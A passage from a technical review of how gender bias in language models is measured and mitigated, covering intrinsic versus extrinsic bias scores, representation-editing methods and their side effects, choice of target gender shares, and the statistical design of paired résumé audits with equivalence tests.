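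The same argument arose over language models. In 2022, Yang Trista Cao and colleagues compared bias scores from sentence pairs with bias in text that models generated, and found little connection between the two. They attributed this partly to noisy data and mismatched measures.

Hadas Orgad and colleagues also blamed the measures. They trained several versions of a classifier to predict people's occupations from biographies, and used a probe to measure how easily gender could be extracted from each version's representations. The probe's score predicted the classifier's bias much better than earlier intrinsic scores had. *Choose Your Lenses* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) then showed that this result depended heavily on the text used for the probe. The score accounted for 57% of the variation in one measure of the classifier's bias when the probe used the same biographies as the classifier, but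 less than 3% when it used WinoBias sentences.

### One measure before and after prompting

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, avoided the mismatch by using one measure and the same WinoBias sentences on both sides. For each occupation $o$, they computed

$$b_o = P(\text{model picks } o \mid \text{male pronoun}) - P(\text{model picks } o \mid \text{female pronoun})$$

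If a model links the pronoun to the carpenter in 80% of sentences with a male pronoun and 30% of those with a female one, the difference, $b_o$, is 50 percentage points. The overall score is the average absolute value of $b_o$ across 40 occupations.

The intrinsic version compares the probabilities the model gives to the two occupations as continuations of the text. The extrinsic version presents the sentence as a multiple-choice question, with or without three worked examples. The table gives the average bias for three of the four models. It omits the fourth, Mistral 7B, because the paper prints identical multiple-choice results for that model and Llama 3 8B.

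| Model | Intrinsic | Multiple choice | With three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.9 | 27.8 | 25.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 22.0 | 9.9 | 11.2 |
| Falcon 40B | 29.5 | 28.2 | 27.1 |

Across the 40 occupations, intrinsic and extrinsic bias had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model. The correlation stayed at 0.90 or above when the researchers gave Llama 3 8B up to 100 worked examples, even when all the examples went against the stereotype. Asking the model to reason step by step also made little difference to the correlation.

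This is strong evidence that the stereotype pattern persists under prompting, but the size of the bias can change a lot. Llama 3 70B's average bias fell by more than half, although the occupations stayed in nearly the same order.

Most anti-bias prompts also left the pattern intact. One exception began with an invented claim that reversed a stereotype, for example that most flutists are men and most drummers are women. This prompt cut the average bias of Llama 3 8B from 27.8 to 9.3 points, but the correlation with the model's intrinsic bias became −0.47, so the model had partly reversed its stereotypes. When "all" replaced "most" in the claim, the model became less accurate on stereotypical sentences than on anti-stereotypical ones, by 80% to 95%.

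Sivakumar and colleagues conclude that developers should reduce bias in the underlying model. They make no claim about causes, and their correlations don't establish that this would reduce bias in prompted answers. Suppose the biases for carpenter, cook and nurse are 60, 10 and −60 before prompting and 30, 5 and −30 after it, which gives a correlation of 1. If an edit reduced the biases before prompting to 6, 1 and −6 but left those after it unchanged, the correlation would still be 1.

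### Removing stereotypes before a decision

Arzaghi and colleagues tested the effect of an intervention directly. They used questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" and "men" as the possible answers, and measured the gap

$$\text{gap} = \frac{|p(\text{stereotypical}) - p(\text{anti-stereotypical})|}{p(\text{stereotypical}) + p(\text{anti-stereotypical})}$$

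If the probabilities are 0.30 and 0.10, the gap is 0.5. An edit that reduced both to 0.001 would bring the gap to zero, but only because the model would hardly ever give either answer. The researchers therefore also checked how well each model predicted ordinary text, and found that this ability barely changed.

Their method is a form of training that changes all of the model's weights. It minimises

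$$L = a\,L_{\text{anti}} - b\,L_{\text{stereo}} + c\,D + d\,K$$

where $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are positive constants. $L_{\text{anti}}$ is smaller when the anti-stereotypical answer is more likely, and $L_{\text{stereo}}$ is smaller when the stereotypical answer is more likely, so training shifts probability towards the anti-stereotypical answer. $D$ penalises any difference between the two probabilities, and $K$ keeps the model close to its original behaviour on neutral prompts. The term $D$ matters because a version without it made Gemma 2 choose the anti-stereotypical answer almost every time, turning a gap of 0.61 in one direction into a gap of 1 in the other.

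The researchers then trained the original and the less biased models to make predictions from personal records. The models had to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, had a job or was a good credit risk. One measure of bias, demographic parity, is the difference between the shares of women and men who get a positive prediction:

$$\text{DP} = |P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid \text{woman}) - P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid \text{man})|$$

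Another measure, equalised odds, makes the same comparison separately for people whose true outcome is positive and those whose true outcome is negative, then adds the two differences. The table shows the paper's results averaged over the three models. The prediction results are also averaged over the three sets of records.

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap on questions like those in training | 0.531 | 0.060 | −89% |
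| Gap on BBQ | 0.500 | 0.341 | −32% |
| Gap on CrowS-Pairs | 0.634 | 0.505 | −20% |
| Equalised odds | 0.270 | 0.248 | −8% |
| Demographic parity | 0.159 | 0.151 | −5% |

The improvement was smaller on tests that were less like the training questions. Still, the predictions usually became fairer. Across demographic parity, equalised odds and the gap in accuracy between women and men, 23 of the 27 comparisons improved, and the predictions' accuracy did not change significantly. The improvements in demographic parity and equalised odds were statistically significant, but the significance test was based only on how many comparisons improved, not by how much. For example, Llama 3.1's demographic parity gap on the income data fell only from 0.308 to 0.303. On the credit data, which has 1,000 records, it rose from 0.050 to 0.118.

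Reducing the stereotypes worked better when combined with adding records with the genders swapped. In one setup, the researchers froze the language model's weights after the first stage and trained a simple classifier on its representations. For Llama 3.1 on the employment data, the demographic parity gap was 0.084 originally, 0.071 after only reducing stereotypes, 0.080 after only adding the swapped records, and 0.014 after doing both.

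But a smaller demographic parity gap isn't always fairer. In the employment data, 51% of the men and 41% of the women had jobs. A model that predicted every case correctly would have a demographic parity gap of 0.10 and an equalised odds gap of 0. Which measure a developer should reduce depends on whether the recorded outcomes are a fair basis for the decision.

### Why the studies disagree

The correlations in *Bias after Prompting* are strong partly because its two tests are similar. In both, the model links the same pronouns to the same occupations, and only the format differs. The loan questions and the income predictions in Arzaghi and colleagues' study have much less in common, so a smaller effect is unsurprising.

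The way a developer adapts the model also matters. A prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so the model keeps its existing associations. Training on a new task changes the weights and can teach the model new associations. If men earn more than women in the training records, the model can learn to predict income from gender, even if it didn't associate the two before.

The studies also address different questions. Sivakumar and colleagues tested whether the occupations with the most bias before prompting also had the most after it, within one model. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared differently edited versions of a system to see whether the version with the better bias score was also fairer in use. A developer choosing between edits needs to know whether a better score reliably means fairer use, and the evidence for that link is much weaker.

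### Biased associations behind unbiased answers

A model can pass a direct test of its attitudes and still make biased associations. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2025) describes a test that Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues published in PNAS in 2025. The model receives a list of words such as "home", "career", "art" and "science", and matches each one with one of two names, such as Julia or Ben. An unbiased model would match the "home" words and the "career" words with Julia equally often.

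Using a word test, Bai and colleagues found biased associations even in models that showed little or no bias when asked about it explicitly. According to Abramski and colleagues, such tests also predict biased behaviour better than scores computed from a model's internal representations. Similarly, the hiring models that had seemed fair showed bias once Karvonen and Marks added realistic details. But the word test makes the model choose a name each time, so it may exaggerate biases that would rarely affect a task in which the model can treat both people alike.

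Reading a model's reasoning isn't a reliable substitute for testing its answers. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared bias in the reasoning and answers of five models on BBQ. The correlation between the two was below 0.6 in most cases. Another language model judged which reasoning was biased, so its mistakes may account for some of the mismatch.

Even scores computed from decisions can conflict. In Orgad and Belinkov's experiment with biographies, one measure was the difference between how often the classifier's predictions of a given occupation were correct for women and for men. Across occupations, the correlation between this difference and the share of women in the training data was 0.71. When the researchers tested the same classifier on equal numbers of women and men in each occupation, the correlation was −0.89.

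*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes a program for ranking job applicants that passed tests based on changes in applicants' scores, how many applicants stayed in the top ten, and differences in error rates. However, measures of the ranking's stability and quality showed differences between versions of the applications. One of the quality measures also flagged the unaltered applications, so a poor result on it can reflect either a weak ranking program or a biased one.

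## What else changes when gender is edited?

An edit can improve every bias score and still make a model worse at something the scores don't measure. In "My sister is a mechanic, and ... fixed the car", the correct pronoun is "she", because "sister" states the mechanic's gender. In "The mechanic said that ...", nothing states it, so any gender the model predicts is a guess. A developer wants to remove the guess without losing the stated gender, but both may depend on the same direction in the model's activations.

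Suppose "sister" puts the gender coordinate at 3, "mechanic" on its own puts it at 1.4, and the midpoint is 2. An edit that moves every activation to the midpoint removes the male lean of "mechanic", but also the gender information from "sister". If later layers still connect mechanics with men by another route, the model may write "he fixed the car" about the sister, where it would have correctly written "she" without the edit.

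In *ProText* (2026), unedited models misgendered a text's main character less than 5% of the time when the text used "he" or "she", but they often added a gender when it used "they" or no pronoun. One model, for example, referred to a social worker of unstated gender as "her" and a "lady". Where the text states a gender, an edit can therefore correct few errors and may introduce new ones.

### Keeping the stated gender

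Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025), in *Dual Debiasing*, measured how much of each kind of gender information survives an edit. They gave Llama models openings such as "The salesperson laughed because" and "The king laughed because", and subtracted the probability of "she" from that of "he" to get a score $y$. Each word also had two ratings from −1 (female) to 1 (male), one for its gender by definition, $x_f$, and one for its gender by stereotype, $x_s$. The researchers then fitted

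$$y = a_s x_s + a_f x_f + b$$

Here $a_s$ is the effect of the stereotype, $a_f$ is the effect of the stated gender, and $b$ is the overall skew towards "he". An ideal edit would bring $a_s$ and $b$ to zero and leave $a_f$ unchanged.

The three edits compared here change weights in the middle and upper layers. DAMA removes a preset number of directions that link stereotypes to pronouns. A second version uses LEACE to choose what to remove. 2DAMA also uses LEACE but keeps the directions that vary mainly with stated gender.

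| Model | Edit | Stereotype, $a_s$ | Stated gender, $a_f$ | Skew towards "he", $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | None | 0.244 | 0.322 | 0.097 |
| Llama 2 13B | DAMA | 0.099 | 0.160 | 0.030 |
| Llama 2 13B | DAMA with LEACE | 0.098 | 0.159 | 0.026 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2DAMA | 0.119 | 0.206 | 0.023 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 0.262 | 0.333 | 0.082 |
| Llama 3 8B | DAMA | 0.069 | 0.090 | 0.144 |
| Llama 3 8B | DAMA with LEACE | 0.084 | 0.157 | 0.082 |
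| Llama 3 8B | 2DAMA | 0.140 | 0.209 | 0.051 |

In Llama 3, DAMA reduced the effect of stated gender almost as much as the effect of stereotypes (73% and 74%). It also increased the overall skew towards "he". 2DAMA reduced the effect of stated gender by only 37%, but it reduced the effect of stereotypes by 47%, compared with 68% for DAMA with LEACE.

The trade-off arises because information about stereotypes overlaps with information about stated gender. In Llama 2 13B, 2DAMA kept 12 to 22 directions in each edited layer and erased hundreds. This removed about 99% of the covariance with stereotypes, but also 54% to 69% of the covariance with stated gender.

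The loss matters more in languages that mark gender on job titles. In German, a male doctor is "der Arzt" and a female doctor is "die Ärztin". Limisiewicz and colleagues edited a translation model and tested it on sentences about people in various professions. In Czech, DAMA with LEACE narrowed the accuracy gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences from 26.3 to 21.6 points, but widened the gap between men and women from 2.1 to 17.7 points, in favour of men. When 2DAMA protected more of the stated gender, the two gaps were 22.4 and 7.2 points.

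### When different treatment is right

Some questions require a model to distinguish between groups. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, assembled 16,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which call for a distinction and half for equal treatment. Some ask which group is overrepresented in an occupation. Another describes a clothing shop that bans headwear for its staff, and asks what the shop may tell a job applicant not to wear. The shop may forbid a baseball cap but not a hijab, because American law requires employers to accommodate religious practice.

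Let $N$ be the number of questions that call for a distinction, $A$ the number of those on which the model picks the right group, and $E$ the number of equal-treatment questions on which it wrongly picks a group. The two measures are

$$\text{difference awareness} = \frac{A}{N}, \qquad \text{contextual awareness} = \frac{A}{A + E}$$

Suppose $N$ is 1,000. A model with 600 correct distinctions and 200 unwarranted ones scores 0.60 and 0.75. If an anti-bias measure reduces these counts to 300 and 50, the scores become 0.30 and 0.86. The model now makes fewer unwarranted distinctions, but it misses most of the real ones.

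Standard fairness tests would show only the improvement. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 of them and found that 32 reward a model for never distinguishing between groups. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two such tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures. The researchers also tried four anti-bias prompts on three of their larger models, and difference awareness fell in nearly every case. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would say that neither gender was when given the prompt.

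The experiment used prompts rather than edits, and its scores combine gender with race, religion and other characteristics, so it doesn't establish that editing a model's internal representation of gender would have the same effect. The risk is still plausible, because an edit that is always on affects answers about labour statistics as well as résumés. Prompts that encouraged distinctions raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness. Half of the question sets also depend on contestable values, such as whether employers should make a special effort to recruit an underrepresented group. Developers therefore have to decide which distinctions a product should make before they can count the loss of one as a side effect.

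### Spillover to other groups

Editing gender can also change how a model treats people of different races, religions or ages. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tried to reduce one kind of bias at a time (gender, profession, race or religion) in ten models with 1 to 7 billion weights, and measured all four kinds each time with StereoSet. Two of their four methods zero a direction in the activations, either in the second-to-last layer or in the last five. The third, BiasEdit, changes some of the weights, and the fourth is an anti-bias prompt.

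StereoSet's combined score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of the 160 experiments. The score for other biases fell significantly in 31.5% of the 480 checks. At the usual threshold for significance, chance alone would produce a significant fall in about 2.5% of such checks. Targeting profession lowered the combined score for profession by 3.16 points on average, so the attempts to reduce occupational stereotypes usually failed.

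The combined score includes language ability, so it can fall without the model becoming more prejudiced. On the stereotype score alone, BiasEdit reduced the targeted bias in 72.5% of its runs, compared with 45% for prompting, 42.5% for zeroing in five layers and 35% for zeroing in one layer. BiasEdit may have done well partly because the researchers trained it on StereoSet examples. Some of the largest spillovers, both good and bad, involved religion, possibly because the researchers had only 78 items about it, so one changed answer moves the percentage by 1.3 points.

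Unlike the successful hiring edit, neither activation edit in the study moved activations to a midpoint. The study is therefore good evidence that simple edits often have side effects, but weaker evidence about affine concept editing.

Training a model to reduce gender bias can also affect its other biases. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three models with direct preference optimisation on 3,847 BBQ questions about gender, then tested them on the benchmark's other categories. Overall accuracy rose in every category for every model. But accuracy fell in all three models on ambiguous questions about physical appearance, where the right answer is always "unknown".

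| Model | Ambiguous, before | Ambiguous, after | Clarified, before | Clarified, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.8 | 77.8 | 47.3 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6 | 43.3 | 68.0 | 88.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.1 | 85.7 | 66.9 | 75.6 |

Llama's accuracy on ambiguous questions also fell by 5.6 points for sexual orientation and 4.0 for disability. These losses don't show in the overall averages because accuracy on clarified questions rose by more.

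One possible explanation is that training made the models more willing to name a person, which helps when the text contains the answer and hurts when it doesn't. This can't fully explain the results, since accuracy on ambiguous questions about race rose in all three models. The results also don't show whether the new wrong answers were stereotypical, because Paraschou and colleagues measured accuracy, not the direction of the errors. The evidence is weakest for Qwen, whose accuracy fell by only 19 questions out of 788. Some of the significance values in its table must be misprints, including a probability of 1.611.

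*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) attributes effects across categories to representations that share the same subspace. The geometry is simple for a midpoint edit. If $k$ is a vector of length 1 for some other property, such as age, the edit changes the activation's position along $k$ by

$$-(h \cdot g - b)(g \cdot k)$$

where $g$ is the gender direction and $b$ is the midpoint. If $h \cdot g$ is 2.8, $b$ is 2 and $g \cdot k$ is 0.3, the activation moves by −0.24 along the age line. A text already at the midpoint doesn't move at all. Spillover at the edited layer should therefore be greatest for strongly gendered texts, and an average over all texts could understate it.

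### Anthropic's experiment with features

In *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024), Anthropic tested whether changing sparse autoencoder features in Claude 3 Sonnet could reduce social bias. The researchers tested 29 of the millions of features. They added a multiple of each feature's direction to the model's activations, with strengths from −20 to 20, and measured bias with the BBQ benchmark.

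General ability remained largely intact at strengths between −5 and 5 for all 29 features. Outside this range, accuracy on MMLU fell sharply, and in some cases the model became unusable. Even within the range, the effects were hard to predict. Increasing the strength of a feature active in discussions of gender bias from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%, although the feature wasn't necessarily active in texts about age.

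The same thing happened with political opinions. Across the same range, a feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration itself changed it by 3.9%. Anthropic had chosen the features by the texts that activated them, not by their effects.

Strengthening either of two features, "Neutrality and Impartiality" or "Multiple perspectives and balance", tended to lower the bias scores in all nine BBQ categories. At a strength of 5, the multiple-perspectives feature reduced the overall score by about 3% and the age score by 17%, with no loss of accuracy on BBQ. The neutrality feature may have slightly reduced accuracy. Using a general feature like these could avoid shifting bias from one group to another, but BBQ uses multiple-choice questions, and a hiring model might behave differently.

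Anthropic also ran a small comparison with prompts on abortion and immigration, and found that the prompts had off-target effects similar in size to those of the edits. Side effects are therefore a reason to test an edit, but they don't necessarily make prompting the better choice.

### Base models and assistants

Most products use post-trained models, and a side effect may differ between a base model and the assistant made from it. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (2025) compared steering against social bias in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotypical outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones. This difference was not visible in summary scores.

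The hypothesized explanation is that fine-tuning makes activations vary more unevenly across directions, so that shifting them along one direction disturbs more unrelated behaviour. Karvonen and Marks did reduce bias in post-trained models, but a developer still can't assume that an edit tested on a base model will be as precise in the finished assistant.

### How narrowly an edit acts

Researchers call an edit specific if it changes the intended behaviour and nothing else. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of specificity. The examples in the table apply its definitions to an edit meant to reduce occupational bias.

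| Kind | What should stay the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General | Fluency and unrelated abilities | The model still solves mathematics problems |
| Control | Behaviour closely related to the target | It still writes "she" after "My sister is a mechanic" |
| Robust | That related behaviour on unfamiliar inputs | It still does so in a long letter full of other people |

An edit can pass the general and control tests but fail the robustness test. For example, Goyal and Daumé steered models to rely on a supplied passage when it contradicted what they had learned in training. The models kept their general abilities and could still answer from memory when given no passage, but they became more likely to answer wrongly when the passage was irrelevant. Similarly, a gender edit tuned on single sentences might preserve stated gender in such sentences but lose it in a long document.

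Few researchers have looked for such failures. Of the 12 earlier papers on steering that Goyal and Daumé reviewed, eight tested fluency or general ability, two tested related behaviour at least in part, and none tested related behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, looked for side effects across 17 datasets. They applied five steering methods to three models with 2 to 8 billion weights, and defined "entanglement" as the typical size of the change in the scores they weren't trying to affect:

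$$\text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y'_i - y_i)^2}$$

where $y_i$ and $y'_i$ are the scores before and after steering. If three scores change by +6, −2 and 0 points, the entanglement is about 3.7. An unintended improvement counts as much as a loss.

Reasoning was the most stable area, with entanglement below 2% in every case. Social behaviour (such as flattering the user) and moral and political judgements changed much more. Steering against bias improved the target scores by less than 20%, perhaps because the models already did well on them. It also unpredictably changed how often two of the models made things up. In one setting, reducing stereotyped answers on BBQ may have made Qwen2.5 7B worse at rejecting openly toxic statements.

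For each method, Siu and colleagues also divided the improvement in bias by the entanglement. Zeroing the difference of means throughout the model scored between 5.2 and 6.8, and affine concept editing at a single layer scored between 2.0 and 4.1. These scores are compatible with the hiring results, because Karvonen and Marks used affine concept editing at every layer and for a different task. Contrastive activation addition scored below zero in two of the three models, where it made the bias worse.

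Steering only when a detector finds a relevant prompt usually reduced entanglement, but it worked poorly for bias. Siu and colleagues suggest that the bias questions were too similar to the ordinary requests they had used to set the detector's threshold, so the edit switched on too often. The same problem could affect a hiring tool, since nearly identical prompts can lead to biased or fair decisions.

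Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, testing 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models with 15 measures. The task was to make the model write about a given concept. Any activation edit that had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt also had larger side effects on average. Side effects generally grew with the strength of the edit. Weak edits sometimes improved unrelated scores, but reversing their direction removed or reversed these gains, so a small disturbance alone doesn't explain them.

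Side effects also tended to be larger when the prompts were not in English. For the smaller Gemma model, adding the difference of means raised the concept score by 0.31 points on a two-point scale, both in English and on average across four other languages. But relevance to the user's request fell by 0.27 points in English and 0.61 in the other languages, while fluency fell by 0.26 and 0.58. A developer who checked only the concept score would have missed these larger side effects.

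The comparison with prompts, like the ranking in *AXBENCH*, may not hold for hiring. The average also gives eleven side effects equal weight, while an employer may care a great deal about some and not at all about others.

A fixed list of tests can find only the side effects that someone thought to test for. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a method that compares the texts a model generates from the same prompts before and after an intervention, looking for systematic differences. The method also limits the proportion of its findings that are false. Without that limit, an auditor who checked 100 unchanged behaviours at the usual 5% significance threshold would expect about five to look changed.

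### Cases with small side effects

Several edits have left general ability almost intact. The hiring edits reduced MMLU accuracy by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. 2DAMA reduced accuracy on two sets of science questions by between 0.5 and 3.6 points, depending on the model.

An edit can also change gender while preserving information about occupations. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes a method that switches Llama 2 7B from words of one gender to words of the other. The basic version made the new gender's words more likely in 99.2% of cases, but it reduced a probe's accuracy at identifying the person's profession from 56.2% to 49.5%. A simpler method, which only matches the group means, worked in 81.4% of cases and left the profession as easy to identify as before. When the model wrote longer text, a modified version of the new method removed all the observed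 words of the original gender, with almost no change in fluency or in how well the profession could be identified.

Outside the study of bias, *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) reports on steering a model with 1.5 billion weights to rely more on the text it receives. At moderate strength, the edit helped on 10.2% of the inputs and hurt on none. MMLU accuracy fell from 42.3% to 40.0%, and accuracy on science questions fell from 75.4% to 75.2%. Neither change was statistically significant, but with only 1,000 questions in each test, a real loss of two points could easily go undetected.

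## What evaluation would show that a mitigation worked?

An evaluation needs a target before it needs data. Suppose that women hold 20% of the jobs in some occupation. Software development in the United States is close to this, at 21% according to *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (2026). A developer who edits a model could aim for any of four results:

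- **Equal treatment:** two people who differ only in gender get the same decision.
- **No guess:** the model doesn't supply a gender that the text leaves open.
- **Workforce share:** 20% of the people the model writes about or selects are women.
- **Equal share:** half of them are women.

### Why the four targets conflict

Suppose one model writes 1,000 stories about a software developer of unstated gender. Another chooses 300 people to interview from 1,000 equally qualified applicants, 400 women and 600 men.

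| Target | Stories | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | No fixed numbers | 120 women, 180 men |
| No guess | No gender in any story | No fixed numbers |
| Workforce share | 200 women, 800 men | 60 women, 240 men |
| Equal share | 500 women, 500 men | 150 women, 150 men |

Equal treatment gives women and men the same 30% chance of an interview. The model would have to interview 15% of the women and 40% of the men to reach the workforce share, or 37.5% of the women and 25% of the men to reach an equal share. In the stories, a model that never mentions gender can't meet either share.

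The case for equal treatment is strongest in hiring, where the decision affects a real person. For this reason, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* rejects a systematic preference for either gender. But the principle of equal treatment doesn't determine which gender a model should give a nurse it invents.

Not guessing a gender makes sense when a model continues a sentence like "The nurse said that ...", especially if the nurse is a real person whom the model might misgender. Writing "they" usually leaves the person's gender open. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, found that only 1.5% of texts that began with a singular "they" later gave the person a gender. But if a model avoids gender throughout a collection of stories, none of them will portray women as software developers.

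Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025), in *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, argue that where a model should be factually accurate, its outputs should match the real-world gender shares in each occupation, since departing from them may mislead people. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Be Generated?*, reply that accurate statistics only describe who holds a job now, which is partly a result of discrimination and barriers to training and promotion. Using those shares as a standard for fiction therefore needs a separate defence. They would accept real-world shares as the standard for a simulation of the workforce or a historical reconstruction.

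For invented characters in a present-day setting, Zheng and colleagues prefer to base the target on the resident population, on the premise that every resident has an equal claim to representation. In the United States, the target is then 49.8% women for every job, almost an equal split. The premise is open to dispute, and they say there is no target without a defended rule for choosing one.

Whether bias is measured against an equal split or the actual workforce affects its size and sometimes whether there is any. Zheng and colleagues asked six leading models to create an American chief executive 30 times each, and between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. That is at least 27 points above an equal split and 44 points above women's actual share of 33%. Shrestha and Srinivasan found that Llama and Qwen models showed no bias relative to an equal split but a notable bias relative to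 the workforce.

A target share is also a property of many outputs, so a single story can't be judged right or wrong against it. This makes some kinds of training unsuitable. In *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, direct preference optimisation did very badly at matching target shares because it pushes a model towards one best answer.

### A test for a résumé screener

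For a résumé screener, equal treatment is the natural target. An auditor could test it as follows:

1. Write down the claim, such as "in each of these ten occupations, changing the candidate's gender changes the interview rate by less than 2 points". Fix the jobs, names, prompts and analysis before seeing any results.
2. Collect real résumés and job advertisements like those the screener will receive, including borderline candidates.
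3. Copy each résumé and change only the signals of gender. Use many names, matched for ethnicity and age. Make some extra pairs in which both names have the same gender.
4. Submit every résumé separately, in the format the product uses.
5. Run the same pairs through the unedited model, the edited model and the control versions.
6. Count the pairs in which the two copies got different decisions.

If $b$ is the number of pairs in which only the man gets an interview, $c$ the number in which only the woman does, and $n$ the number of all pairs, the gap is

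$$\Delta = \frac{b - c}{n}$$

In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker (2026) describe a similar procedure for insurance prices. They warn that choosing the tests or the tolerance after seeing the data makes the stated error rates unreliable.

The test sample should include borderline candidates, because a screener that accepts everyone shows no gap between groups. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested nine open models on résumés that signalled different ethnic backgrounds, and most of the models shortlisted every candidate. The sample should also include some clearly unqualified candidates, to check whether the edited model still rejects them.

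Chen and Xiao's results also support submitting résumés separately. When they made models choose between two candidates, most models favoured whichever candidate came first, and one group appeared to be selected only 0.39 times as often as another, which would normally suggest severe discrimination. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared one in at least 94% of comparisons, and the apparent discrimination disappeared.

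The same-gender pairs show how often any change of name alters a decision. In the audit in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, GPT-5.4-mini gave different decisions in 3,422 of 48,048 pairs, or 7%. Of these, 1,738 favored the man and 1,684 favored the woman, so the gap was almost zero. If two women's names also led to different decisions 7% of the time, the differences would reflect sensitivity to names in general rather than to gender. A much lower figure would suggest that gender affects many decisions, but favors men and women about equally often.

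### How many résumés the test needs

Suppose that an auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gap, such as interview rates of 31% and 29%, at the usual 5% significance level. If the women and men have different résumés, the number needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.31 \times 0.69 + 0.29 \times 0.71)}{0.02^2} \approx 8{,}200$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The second bracket measures how much decisions vary between candidates, and most of that variation is unrelated to gender.

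Pairs remove most of this variation because both copies describe the same candidate. If 5% of pairs get different decisions, a 2-point gap means that one gender wins in 3.5% of pairs and the other in 1.5%. The number of pairs needed is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.05 - 0.02^2)}{0.02^2} \approx 970$$

The 5% assumption is realistic. The thirteen models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* made different decisions within 2.3% to 13.7% of gender pairs, depending on the model. Those two rates would require about 430 and 2,700 pairs respectively, so a small pilot is worth running first.

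These figures assume that the pairs are independent, but pairs built around the same job advertisement are not, because a quirk of the advertisement can affect them all. That audit used four sets of candidates per advertisement and calculated margins of error by resampling whole advertisements. Rerunning the same résumés adds no information if the screener always gives the same answer to the same input, so the auditor needs more résumés and more jobs.

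To show that an edit reduced the gap, the auditor has to test the change itself. Suppose the gap is 2.1 points before the edit and 1.9 after, each with a standard error of 1 point. Only the first is statistically significant, but the gap has shrunk by just 0.2 points. Since both models are tested on the same pairs, the auditor can subtract the "after" result from the "before" result for each pair and calculate a confidence interval for the average difference.

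### Why "no significant gap" does not mean "fair"

In a hypothetical audit of only 200 résumé pairs, the model favours the man in seven pairs, the woman in three and neither in the rest. The gap is 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.1 to 5.1. The interval includes zero, so the gap isn't statistically significant, but it also includes a gap of 5 points. If a non-significant gap counted as a pass, a developer could make almost any model pass by testing fewer résumés.

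An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the developer. It starts from the assumption that the gap is at least as large as some margin $\delta$, and looks for evidence against that:

$$H_0: |\Delta| \ge \delta \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: |\Delta| < \delta$$

At the 5% level, a model passes if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. The interval is 90% because the test checks each end separately at 5%. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) recommends reporting the interval along with the margin $\delta$, so readers can see whether the model would pass with a different margin.

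Huang and Hooker allow three verdicts. A model passes if the interval is inside the margin and fails if the interval is entirely outside it. If the interval crosses an edge of the margin, there is too little information to decide. The table applies a 1-point margin to the 200-pair example and to three models from *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. Positive numbers indicate bias in favour of men. The table's 95% intervals are slightly wider than the test requires, but using them doesn't change the verdicts.

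| Case | Gap | 95% interval | Significant? | Equivalence verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200-pair example | 2.0 | −1.1 to 5.1 | No | Too little information |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.11 | −0.14 to 0.35 | No | Pass |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.18 | −0.34 to −0.03 | Yes | Pass |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −5.80 | −6.12 to −5.48 | Yes | Fail |

Gemma's gap is statistically significant only because the audit was so large. The two passes apply to the average gap across the audit's jobs, all of which were entry-level.

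Evaluators can't derive the margin from statistics. Huang and Hooker cite a common standard for adverse impact, under which one group's rate should be at least 80% of the other's. If one group's interview rate were 30%, the other's could be as low as 24%, a gap of 6 points. A 6-point margin is loose, since even the 4.8-point gap in the PNAS hiring simulation is smaller. With a 2-point gap, an employer screening 5,000 women would interview about 100 fewer of them than if they had been men.

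An equivalence test can need more data than an ordinary one. With a 2-point margin and 5% of pairs getting different decisions, a model with no gap at all has an 80% chance of passing if the auditor uses about 1,070 pairs. If the model's true gap is 1 point, adapting Huang and Hooker's planning formula gives

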